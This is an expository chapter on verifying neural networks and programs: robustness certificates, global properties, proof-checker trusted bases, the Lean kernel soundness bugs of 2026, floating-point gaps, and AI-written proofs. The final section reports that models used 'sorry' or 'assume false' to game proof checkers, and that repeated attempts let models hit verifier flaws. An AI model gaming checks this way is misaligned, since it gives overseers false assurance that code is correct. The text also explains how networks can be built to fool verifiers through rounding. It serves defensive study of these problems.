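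Attackers don't choose their inputs at random. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant faults in it that no efficient test can find.

### Why small neighbourhoods can't cover the input space

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. A neighbourhood that lets each value move 8 steps up or down spans 16 of the 255 steps, about a sixteenth of the range. Covering every possible image would take at least

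$$\left(\frac{255}{16}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{3694}$$

neighbourhoods. For the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, the same calculation gives about a million.

Most of those images are noise that no camera would produce, but covering only the realistic ones would require a formal description of them, which nobody has. Even if realistic images varied in only 50 independent ways, covering them would take about 10<sup>60</sup> neighbourhoods of the same relative size.

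No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, so even unlimited computing power couldn't verify that one is. Suppose someone turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog by a series of changes, each smaller than ε. If the network were locally robust with radius ε at every image along the way, its output would never change, so it would put the cat and the dog in the same class.

### Global properties

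A global property covers all or a large region of the input space, so it must allow the classification to change somewhere.

One such property is *monotonicity*, which means that raising a given input never lowers the output. A lender might want this for income and credit score. In a ReLU network, it holds if the output's slope with respect to that input is not negative in any linear region. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) describes a training method that penalises negative slopes at randomly chosen points and then tries to prove that there are none anywhere. If the proof fails, the developer increases the penalty and trains again.

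A Lipschitz bound is global too, since its constant L applies at every input. Certificates based on it are also fast enough to compute for each input as it arrives, so the user doesn't have to extrapolate from a test set. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified each input in milliseconds and applied the check to a test set of 500,000. But every certificate depends on the same constant, so an error in L can affect all of them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, point out that earlier programs often relied on power iteration, which approaches a layer's true constant from below. If it stops early, L is too small and some certificates may be false. The three researchers wrote a replacement in Dafny and proved it correct.

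### Comparing two runs

Other global properties compare two runs of the same network. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use this one, for a region Ω and one output f:

$$\text{for all } x, x' \in \Omega \text{ with } \|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon:\quad |f(x) - f(x')| \le \delta$$

A verifier can treat the two runs as one larger network, but bounding each run separately gives bounds that are too loose. For example, suppose two inputs to a single ReLU lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of 1. But a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so the outputs differ by at most 0.1. Tools for this problem therefore also track bounds on the differences through the network, which lets them cover a huge input space without dividing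 it into small neighbourhoods.

For classifiers, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, require every input within ε of x to get the same class as x if the network's confidence at x is above a threshold. Confidence is the top class's share after the scores are converted into positive numbers that add up to 1. This exempts inputs near the boundary between two classes, where the network's confidence is low.

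The previous method had handled at most 15 ReLUs. The table shows the lowest threshold at which their tool, TwoSafe, proved the property within two hours for ε = 0.001:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Region | Confidence threshold | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | All normalised inputs | 60% | 1.3 s |
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | All normalised inputs | 90% | 0.7 s |
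| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | Three inputs limited to narrow ranges | 70% | 6,742 s |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | All normalised inputs | 60% | 1.4 s |

The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. With ε = 0.01, TwoSafe could prove the property for this network only at a threshold of 99%. A weaker version of the property requires agreement only when the network is confident about both inputs. TwoSafe proved it at a threshold of 90% and found a counterexample at 60%.

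Splitting the input space, a standard step in branch and bound, can leave pairs of nearby inputs unchecked. If a tool cuts an input's range at 0 and checks each half separately, it never compares −0.0004 with 0.0004. TwoSafe makes the parts overlap so that every such pair falls within at least one part.

Fukuda and colleagues tested their own tool, SABRE, on 817 problems with networks of up to 9,518 neurons. An earlier tool solved 115 of them, and SABRE solved another 204 by splitting on whether a difference is positive or negative. More than 60% remained unsolved. For the image networks, the region Ω was only a small box around one photograph, so "global" there refers to pairs of inputs, not to the whole input space.

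These networks are tiny compared with VGG16. The standard specification format, VNN-LIB, also had no way to state a property of two runs or two networks until version 2.0 in 2026. Ladner and colleagues list new benchmarks for monotonicity and for comparing networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. The user makes many noisy copies of an input by adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each coordinate, runs the network f on each copy, and takes the most common answer. The *smoothed classifier* g returns the class that f is most likely to give under this noise.

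Suppose that f assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability at least p, where p is above 1/2, and that the other classes share the rest. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g then returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, so a standard normal variable falls below Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

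The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the input by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Class A loses the most probability if its inputs fill everything on one side of a flat boundary and the cloud moves straight towards the other side. The probability of A then falls from p to

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big)$$

which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than R.

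Nobody can compute the probability p of class A exactly for a large network, so users estimate a lower limit by sampling. If the network assigns class A to all 100,000 noisy copies, they can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of about 1.9. The certificate's stated chance of error is the remaining 0.1%, so among 10,000 such certificates, up to ten on average could rest on an overestimate of p. Each certificate also takes 100,000 runs of the network.

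The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier g, not to the original network f. Even if f misclassifies x itself, or an input right next to it, g can still be certified at x as long as f gives the right class to most noisy copies of x. So a developer who certifies g but deploys f without the noise has no guarantee.

The radius can also amount to a very small change in each input value. A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a VGG16 input, changes each one by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but p usually falls because the noise hides more of the image.

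### When the program or network changes

A proof about a neural network or program applies only to the specific weights or code that were verified. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, quantisation rounds them to fewer bits, and a patch changes the code. After any of these, the property may still hold, but someone has to prove it again.

When an ordinary program changes, much of the earlier verification often still holds. Dafny verifies each method using only the specifications of the methods it calls, so a change inside one method leaves the other proofs valid if that method still meets its specification. Neural networks can rarely be divided into separately verified parts like this. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, note that most updates change weights across one or many layers.

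The tool IVAN reuses the way the old proof split the problem into cases. In one example, branch and bound computed bounds nine times for the original network. Four of the bounds were too loose, so those cases were split further, and the other five proved the final cases. For the updated network, IVAN can start from those five cases. After it drops splits that helped little the first time, only three cases are left. IVAN computes new bounds for each case on the updated network, so a poor choice of cases wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

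IVAN verified updated image classifiers on average 2.4 times as fast as verification from scratch, and updated ACAS Xu networks 3.8 times as fast. Its best speedup was 43 times. Checking an updated network therefore still typically takes between a quarter and two-fifths as long as starting again.

A developer can also prove that the old and new networks give similar outputs. TwoSafe builds on VeryDiff, which bounds the difference between two networks' outputs on the same input. Suppose that, throughout a region, the old network scores the right class at least m above every other class, and no class's score differs by more than d between the two networks. The right class then leads by at least m − 2d in the new network. If m is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the lead is still at least 0.3, so local robustness carries over. This method suits small changes such as mild quantisation, but it fails if the old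 proof established only a small margin.

Other methods save work across many questions about one unchanged network. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a method that checks whether all possible values at some layer lie inside a set for which an earlier proof already established the result. Up to 95% of new questions matched, but the time saved can be much smaller. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) reports speedups of 1.01 to 1.91 times where matches were common enough, and slowdowns of up to 14% where they were rare. Its tool first tests whether sharing is worthwhile, which cut the average slowdown in such cases from 10.1% to 1.6%.

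*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses combinations of neuron states that an earlier search found to be impossible. A combination that is impossible for one set of inputs is also impossible for any subset of it, but a change to the weights can make the combination possible.

### A controller and its surroundings

When a neural network controls a vehicle, its outputs affect its next inputs, so a proof about one run of the network can't show on its own that the vehicle stays safe. Engineers have to combine the proof with a model of how the vehicle responds.

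Suppose a vehicle must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its lane. Let x be its position and u(x) the sideways correction that the network chooses. A verifier proves that

$$\text{for all } x \in [-1, 1]:\quad |x + u(x)| \le 0.5$$

In the model of the surroundings, the next position is x + u(x) + w, where w is a drift of at most 0.4 metres in either direction. The next position is then at most 0.9 metres from the centre, so the same argument applies to the step after that, and the vehicle never leaves its lane. But a gust that moves the vehicle 0.6 metres would break the assumption about drift and could put it 1.1 metres from the centre, even though the proof about the network would still be correct.

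This kind of proof generally needs a set S of states in which every state is safe and one step from any state leads to another state in S. The competition benchmark cersyve requires tools to check both properties over a whole bounded state space, in control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. Each instance combines the controller, the certificate that defines S and the model of the system's motion into a single network.

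That model can be an approximation. In another benchmark, a small ReLU network replaces a drone's equations of motion. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 stability properties and refuted the other 12. To apply these proofs to a real drone, one must also either assume that the network predicts the drone's motion accurately enough or prove the properties with an allowance for the network's error, as with w above.

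The problem is harder for systems that use cameras, because nobody can write down equations for everything a camera might see. In a benchmark about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, a second network generates the images from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variations in the scene. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the stated ranges, but they don't cover a wet taxiway with reflections if the generator never produces one.

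Engineers can check some of these assumptions while the system is running. In the lane example, the vehicle can measure its drift after each step and switch to a fallback, such as slowing down, when the drift approaches 0.4 metres. The fallback needs its own proof, which must cover larger drifts than the controller's proof does.

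## What must be trusted besides the proof

The proof that the vehicle stays in its lane depended on an assumption about drift, on the verifier having no bug that affected the result, and on the vehicle's computer calculating nearly the same outputs as the verifier did. The *trusted base* of a verified claim is everything that must work correctly for the claim to be true. It doesn't include the programmer or the training process, because the proof covers what they produced.

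For a program proved correct in a proof assistant, the trusted base includes:

- the specification, with its model of the machine and the surroundings
- the logic of the proof assistant, which must not allow anyone to prove a contradiction
- the kernel, along with the compiler, arithmetic library and hardware that it runs on
- the compiler that translates the proved program (unless someone has verified it too, as with CompCert), and the operating system and processor underneath

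For a verified neural network, it includes:

- the specification
- the whole verifier, or only a proof checker if the verifier supplies proofs
- the conversion of the trained network into the verifier's file format, and the code that scales the inputs
- the software library and hardware that run the network, which must compute nearly the same function as the one the verifier analysed

### Why kernels are small

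In Lean, a theorem is a type and a proof is an expression that should have that type. The kernel works out the expression's type and accepts the proof if the type matches the theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* explains that Lean keeps the kernel small so that users don't have to trust the tactics that build proofs.

A bug in the kernel is more serious than one in a tactic because no later step catches it. The usual sign of such a *soundness bug* is a proof of False, a statement that has no valid proof. Every statement follows from False, so a proof of False can be used to prove anything.

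According to *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), nobody ever reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel. Lean 4 kept a kernel written in C++ but added features to make it faster, including arithmetic on very large numbers, a built-in way to extract a field from a record, and "nested" type definitions. These additions introduced some soundness bugs. Carneiro concludes that good intentions are not enough and that developers need testing, independent reimplementation and formal verification. Testing helps least of these, because soundness bugs are rare and tend to occur in cases the developers never thought to test.

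A second kernel, written by other people in another language, is the most common safeguard. A bogus proof then has to get past both.

### The failures of 2026

In 2026 AI models became good at finding kernel bugs. People working with one model found seven in the kernel of Rocq. Rocq already had a history of kernel bugs, which Carneiro attributes to complicated interactions between the kernel's many features. Its developers keep a public list of critical bugs.

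Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week in July. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The Lean (2026) release notes play down its importance. To exploit it, a malicious program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The second was harder to dismiss. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

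skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, reproduces much of the developers' account of the cause. Lean users can define a type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might be a node with a list of smaller trees. Because the new type appears inside another type (here, "list"), the kernel generates an auxiliary type to handle the definition. If the outer type had a parameter that its members never used, this parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked what someone had put there. An expression that made no sense could therefore pass, and the kernel could end up accepting a proof of False.

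Ordinary Lean code can't trigger this bug, because an earlier stage checks the same expression. Triggering it requires a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel.

Nanoda did check the expression that Lean's kernel skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. When a proof extracted a field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and a fix had been available for about a week, so the disproof passed only an out-of-date version of nanoda.

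Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day (Lean, 2026). A bogus proof of an obscure lemma about some program might have gone unnoticed for much longer, because it would have attracted less scrutiny than a refutation of a famous conjecture.

Three more ways to prove False came to light by September. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported all of them after using the company's internal models to look for bugs. According to Lean (2026), they too require a deliberately constructed input:

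- The kernel remembered which pairs of expressions it had found equal, and combined these results in a way that made its answer depend on the order of earlier questions.
- A test for whether an expression was a proposition answered "no" in some cases where it should have rejected the expression, so the kernel skipped a safety check.
- A counter in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses, could overflow on a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory and corrupt the kernel's data.

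The same release requires a newer version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean unsound in rare cases. So problems appeared that year in all three additions Carneiro had named: large-number arithmetic, field extraction and nested types.

Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

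### Do independent checkers fail independently?

The events of 2026 weaken the usual argument for a second checker, which assumes that the two checkers' errors are independent. If each checker accepts one bogus proof in a thousand, independence means that both accept the same one only once in a million. The table shows what happened with nanoda and with Carneiro's checker lean4lean, which is itself written in Lean.

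| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | nanoda | lean4lean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchecked parameter (July) | Not affected, but an old version accepted the disproof through another bug | Affected |
| Order of questions (September) | Rejects the known exploits | Not reported |
| Test for propositions (September) | Accepted the bogus proof | Believed unaffected |
| Overflowing counter (September) | Unaffected, since it doesn't use Lean's runtime | Not reported |

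Lean4lean shared the July bug because Carneiro had ported that part of its code from the official kernel. Checkers written separately can also fail on the same inputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program independently, ran the programs on a million test cases, and found that several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

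The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, shows a similar pattern. In late November 2026 it listed 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. Nine checkers accepted at least one invalid proof, and six of those accepted the same one. Some of the six are variants of each other, so they amount to about four separate failures. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97, but their developers know the tests, so this is little evidence that they would reject a proof exploiting a new bug.

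The calculation also assumes that bogus proofs turn up by chance. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but an attacker only needs one bogus proof that both checkers accept. If each checker has a bug, the attacker may be able to combine them in one proof even if the bugs are unrelated, as in the Collatz disproof. The risk then depends on whether such a combination exists and how hard it is to find, and AI models are making the search easier.

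Kumar believes the two bugs came to light at nearly the same time by coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested instead that models strong enough to find the bug had only just become available. If Breitner is right, we should expect more such bugs to be found for a while, then fewer as developers use the same models to find and fix them.

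A second checker is still worth running. It would have stopped the Collatz disproof if it had been up to date, and it stopped the exploits that depended on the order of questions. Each additional checker also forces an attacker to find another bug. The organisations that certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November benefited from both these repairs and several checkers.

### How strictly to check a Lean proof

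The right amount of checking depends on where the proof came from. In its guide to validating proofs, Lean distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It counts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. The guide describes four levels of checking:

| Check | What it adds | What the user still trusts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel has accepted this theorem's proof | That earlier theorems are complete and nobody has added a false axiom |
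| List the axioms used | Finds gaps and extra axioms anywhere in the proof | The authors of imported libraries |
| Replay the stored proofs through the kernel (lean4checker) | Catches code that adds theorems without checking them | That no code has tampered with the stored files or the computer |
| Build in a sandbox, export, and recheck with several checkers (comparator) | Protects against actively malicious proofs | The sandbox, comparator, the logic, the statement, and that the checkers don't share a bug |

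At the last level, the user writes the theorem in a separate trusted file, and comparator confirms that the supplied proof proves that exact statement. But comparator relies on the checkers it runs. Proofs that exploited the July bug still passed comparator unless the user had added an up-to-date external checker.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, shows why the list of axioms matters. It describes a very short "proof" that earned Lean's blue check marks. The company was using GPT-5.6 to test a method of reviewing code when it found a mismatch between the logical definition and the compiled version of a function that extracts part of a string. For a position far beyond the end of the string, the logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole string. Lean can optionally use compiled code to speed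 up a proof, and the two results together gave a contradiction.

The "proof" relied on compiled code, not on a kernel bug. Running compiled code inside a proof adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone who listed the axioms of the "proof" would have seen.

### Checkers with a soundness proof

If bugs in checkers are the problem, an obvious response is to prove a checker correct. For Lean, this takes two theorems, which Carneiro described in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023):

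1. The checker accepts only what follows from Lean's rules.
2. Those rules can't prove False.

He was more worried about the first, because a large program has many places where trivial mistakes can occur. The July bug confirmed his concern, since the mistake was in the kernel's code and not in Lean's rules.

Lean4lean is a step towards the first theorem. It can check all of Mathlib and takes 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Carneiro wrote a formal description of Lean's rules and proved that parts of the checker follow them, which led him to a soundness bug in the official kernel. But he notes a gap in the theory's treatment of types that users define by listing their members. The July bug was in this area, so lean4lean's partial proof did not protect against it.

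Con-leche is a newer checker, also written in Lean, with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof. In the Arena's tests it gave no wrong verdicts and declined to judge nine of the 247 proofs whose correct verdict is known, which soundness allows. It checked Mathlib in 17 minutes, compared with 34 for the official kernel and 40 for lean4lean, so a soundness proof doesn't have to make a checker slow.

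Even with such a proof, we must trust that the formal description of Lean's rules is accurate and that the rules are consistent. No proof in Lean can establish their consistency without assuming something stronger, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which also applies to ZF. The soundness proof must also be checked, and if only one kernel checked it, a bug in that kernel could let a flawed proof through. The Arena uses con-leche's own library, presumably including the proof, as a test, and most of the other checkers accept the library.

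The compiler and runtime must also be trusted, because a proof about a checker's source code doesn't rule out faults in them. The overflowing counter shows how this could matter, since con-leche and lean4lean use the same runtime as every other Lean program. A checker written in Rust avoids that fault but has no soundness proof, which is a good reason to run it alongside a Lean checker.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

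Proof assistants usually work with exact mathematics, but neural networks run on *floating-point* numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. The usual single-precision format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2<sup>24</sup> = 16,777,216, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218.

With rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In single precision,

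$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0 \qquad\text{but}\qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1$$

In the first calculation, the computer rounds 2<sup>24</sup> + 1 to 2<sup>24</sup>, losing the 1. The second gives the exact answer. A neuron adds up hundreds or thousands of terms, and the order of addition depends on the library and the hardware, which may split the sum among many processors.

Carefully written verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, for instance by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact value. But the interval may not contain the value the deployed network computes. A verifier that uses the second order above gets an interval from 1 to 1, since nothing needs rounding, while a network that uses the first order outputs 0.

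In 2025, Szász and colleagues called a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for the network as it runs. They proved that interval methods and related methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound. They then built networks with neurons that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, as in the example, and make the network behave well in the form the verifier analyses but badly once deployed. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

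These networks were designed to deceive. In an ordinary trained network, rounding errors are usually tiny and affect a verdict only when an output is very close to its limit. But a user who buys a network can't assume it is ordinary, and verification is supposed to work without trust in the supplier.

### Making allowance for rounding

A verifier can cover every order of addition by widening its bounds. For a weighted sum of n terms, a standard result limits the error, provided that no number becomes too large or too small for the format:

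$$|\text{computed} - \text{exact}| \le \frac{nu}{1 - nu} \sum_k |w_k x_k|$$

Here u is the largest relative error in one operation, which is 2<sup>−24</sup> in single precision. For a neuron with 3,072 inputs, the allowance is about 0.018% of the sum on the right. In the example with 2<sup>24</sup>, the allowance is about 6, so the verifier could conclude only that the result lies between about −5 and 7. It would then usually return "unknown", which is the right answer for a network built to exploit rounding.

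The allowances grow as errors pass from layer to layer, and low precision makes them much larger. In half precision, u is 2<sup>−11</sup>. If the hardware also keeps its running totals in half precision, nu is 1.5 for 3,072 inputs, and the formula no longer gives a limit. Actual errors are typically much smaller than the allowance because they partly cancel, but a proof can't assume this cancellation.

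If the total rounding error in each score is at most e, the margin between two classes can shrink by at most 2e. A proof that the exact margin always exceeds 2e therefore covers the deployed network too. Murray's 2026 certifier applies this idea to Lipschitz bounds.

Rounding can also make the certificate wrong. It led one published certifier to compute a Lipschitz bound L of 0 for a network with just two weights. A bound of 0 means the output never changes, so the guaranteed radius M/(√2·L) becomes infinite and the certifier counts every answer as robust.

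Rounding could make a program compute a Lipschitz constant that is too small. Take the network f(x) = w₂ ReLU(w₁x) with w₁ = 10<sup>−23</sup> and w₂ = 10<sup>19</sup>. For positive x, the output is x/10,000, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0.0001. But many programs find a layer's constant by squaring the weights and taking a square root at the end. The square of w₁ is 10<sup>−46</sup>, which is too small for single precision and rounds to zero. The program then computes 0 for the first layer and, because it multiplies the layers' constants together, 0 for the whole network. Nobody would train such a network by accident, but a dishonest supplier could make one.

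### Verifying the code that runs

Verifying the network's actual program could avoid the gap between exact and rounded arithmetic. Software verifiers for C already model floating-point operations bit by bit. In 2025 Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested such verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in plain C. The problems range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

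In one test, eight leading software verifiers on average solved 11% of the neural-network verification problems and gave wrong verdicts on about 3%, so roughly one verdict in five was wrong. These tools model rounding, but they have bugs and can't handle most of the problems. The best specialised tools solve every ACAS Xu instance, but they treat the arithmetic as exact. For now, a developer mostly has to choose between a strong tool that analyses an idealised network and a weak one that analyses the real program.

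### When a counterexample nearly works

Rounding complicates "violated" verdicts too, even though a user can run the network on the counterexample. Suppose the property is that a network's output stays below 4, and the highest output in exact arithmetic is 3.99995. The property is true, but a tool whose calculations are off by 0.0001 may report an input at which the output seems to reach 4. When the competition's organisers run the network on that input, they get a value close to 3.99995.

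VNN-COMP's tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup> is fair to a tool that finds an input that doesn't clearly break the property. Until 2026, though, another tool could lose 150 points because of the same input, even if it had correctly answered "holds". Now only an input that clearly breaks the property counts against other tools.

This rule is sensible for a competition between tools that reason about exact numbers, but a user who plans to deploy the network should be more cautious. An output within 0.00005 of a limit may cross it on other hardware, so it is safer to verify a slightly stricter property, such as "below 3.999". In this example the stricter property fails, and the counterexample is then indisputable.

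### Verifiers that supply proofs

A verifier can also supply a certificate when it reports that a property holds. In 2022 Omri Isac, Clark Barrett and colleagues extended Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, to produce a proof with each such verdict.

Once a verifier has split the problem far enough to fix the state of the relevant ReLUs, each remaining case is a list of linear inequalities. Suppose that in one case the output is 2x₁ − 3x₂, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 2.5. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 2 and 3:

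$$2 \times (x_1 \le 1) \ \text{ plus } \ 3 \times (-x_2 \le 0) \quad\text{gives}\quad 2x_1 - 3x_2 \le 2$$

This rules out any output above 2.5. The proof still works if the multipliers are slightly off. With 2.001 instead of 2, the checker gets 2.001x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 2.001. Since x₁ isn't negative, 2x₁ − 3x₂ is also at most 2.001, which is below 2.5. A verifier can therefore search with fast floating-point arithmetic, as long as the checker computes exactly and the property holds by some margin.

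A complete proof is a tree. Each branching point records how the verifier split a case, and each end point has its own multipliers. The checker confirms that the splits cover every possibility and that every end point gives a contradiction.

On ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced proofs almost every time and took only slightly longer than it did without them. But a search that needs a billion cases produces a proof with a billion end points. No one has produced proofs of this kind for a network near the size of VGG16, which has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. The tools that handle such networks run bound propagation on GPUs, and converting those calculations into a form that a simple program can check exactly would take a lot of work.

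Marabou's original checker was a C++ program, so users still had to trust that program and its arithmetic. Remi Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a replacement in Imandra, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. Imandra's exact arithmetic also removes rounding from the check. The replacement is slower, because exact fractions can grow to hundreds of digits, while a floating-point number has a fixed size.

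We therefore need to trust Imandra and the proved checker instead of Marabou. The certificate still applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it needs an allowance for rounding error before it applies to the network that runs.

### A verified robustness certifier

Tobler and colleagues used Dafny to verify the certifier itself, instead of having it supply a proof with each answer. This is practical because a Lipschitz certifier is a shorter program than a branch-and-bound verifier. The certifier's main task is to compute an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant.

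Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its true constant is 2. Power iteration starts from some vector, applies the layer repeatedly and measures how much the vector stretches. From (1, 1), the successive estimates are 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997, all too low. If it starts from (0, 1), every estimate is 1.

Gram iteration is safer because it approaches the constant from above, so the program can stop at any point and still have a valid upper limit. It multiplies the layer's matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then takes a further root to undo the multiplication. Repeating the multiplication brings the limit closer to the constant. For this layer, the limit is 2.24 before any multiplication, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two.

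Most of the effort in verification goes into writing the proof. Computing the Lipschitz constants takes longer with exact arithmetic than with floating-point arithmetic, but the program does this only once for each network. The method works only for networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants, because the bounds for an ordinary network are correct but far too large to certify anything.

The proof of the certifier also depends on software that must be trusted. Z3, the solver behind Dafny, is a large program that uses many search techniques, and Dafny has no small kernel that rechecks Z3's answers. A soundness bug in Z3, or in Dafny's translation of programs into formulas, could let a faulty certifier pass verification.

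## Programs and proofs written by AI systems

Writing proofs has always been the most laborious part of verifying software, and for decades only a few specialists could do it. Language models now write many of these proofs, and often the programs as well. There is no guarantee that a model's output is correct, but a proof checker can reject invalid proofs.

### Propose, check, repair

In *vericoding*, a model gets a formal specification and has to write a program along with a proof that the program meets it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, used a typical procedure:

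1. The model receives a file that contains the specification, with gaps for the code and the proof.
2. The model fills in the gaps.
3. A script looks for known ways of cheating, and the verifier checks the completed file.
4. If either one finds a problem, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a non-empty list, and the model's first attempt in Dafny is:

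```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The code is right, but Dafny can't prove either postcondition (the `ensures` lines) because the loop has no invariant. On its second attempt, the model adds two lines below `while`:

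```
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
```

When the loop ends, i equals the length of the list, so the first postcondition follows. The second still fails because nothing guarantees that m is in the list. The third attempt adds `invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m`, which completes the proof. The error messages showed which claims lacked a proof, but the model had to work out how to prove them. It can also change the code between attempts to fix a bug or make the proof easier.

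Users don't need to trust the model, just as they don't need to trust the supplier in proof-carrying code, because they rely only on the finished proof. Failed attempts do no harm if the verifier is sound. If it isn't, each attempt gives the model another chance to hit a flaw, and the kernel bugs of 2026 showed that models can find such flaws.

An easier way to cheat is to use the commands that proof languages provide for leaving a step unproved while working on the rest. Lean's `sorry` stands in for any missing proof, and Dafny's `assume` adds a statement without proving it. Since everything follows from a false statement, `assume false` is enough to prove any postcondition. Models have used such commands to get their answers accepted, so the script in step 3 checks for them.

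A verifier checks only what is in the specification. The usual specification for sorting doesn't cover speed, for example, so a slow program can meet it as well as a fast one. Definitions can also contain errors that no checker will detect. In *Quantum Cryptography and Autoformalization in Lean* (2026), an AI system defined a protocol in which two parties compute a key from both of their secret strings, although neither party had access to both. A human reviewer had to catch the mistake, because Lean can check proofs about an impossible protocol as easily as about any other.

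### What a proof cost before AI

The usual point of comparison is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in the proof assistant Isabelle. They reported in 2009 that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof about 200,000 lines. The proof showed that the C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

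Verifying the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing it. Eleven of the 20 went into the proof itself, and the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years. They had also designed the kernel with verification in mind, and changed the code in 54 places just to make it easier to prove correct.

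### The vericoding benchmark

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for the programming language Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. The tasks came from earlier benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and language models translated many of them from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 remained for the experiments. One task is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of zeros and ones. The result must be another such list whose value is the sum of the inputs' values.

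The researchers used ordinary commercial models with no special training and allowed five attempts on most tasks. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models' success rate in Dafny on an easier kind of task, in which the program already exists and only the proof is missing, had also risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

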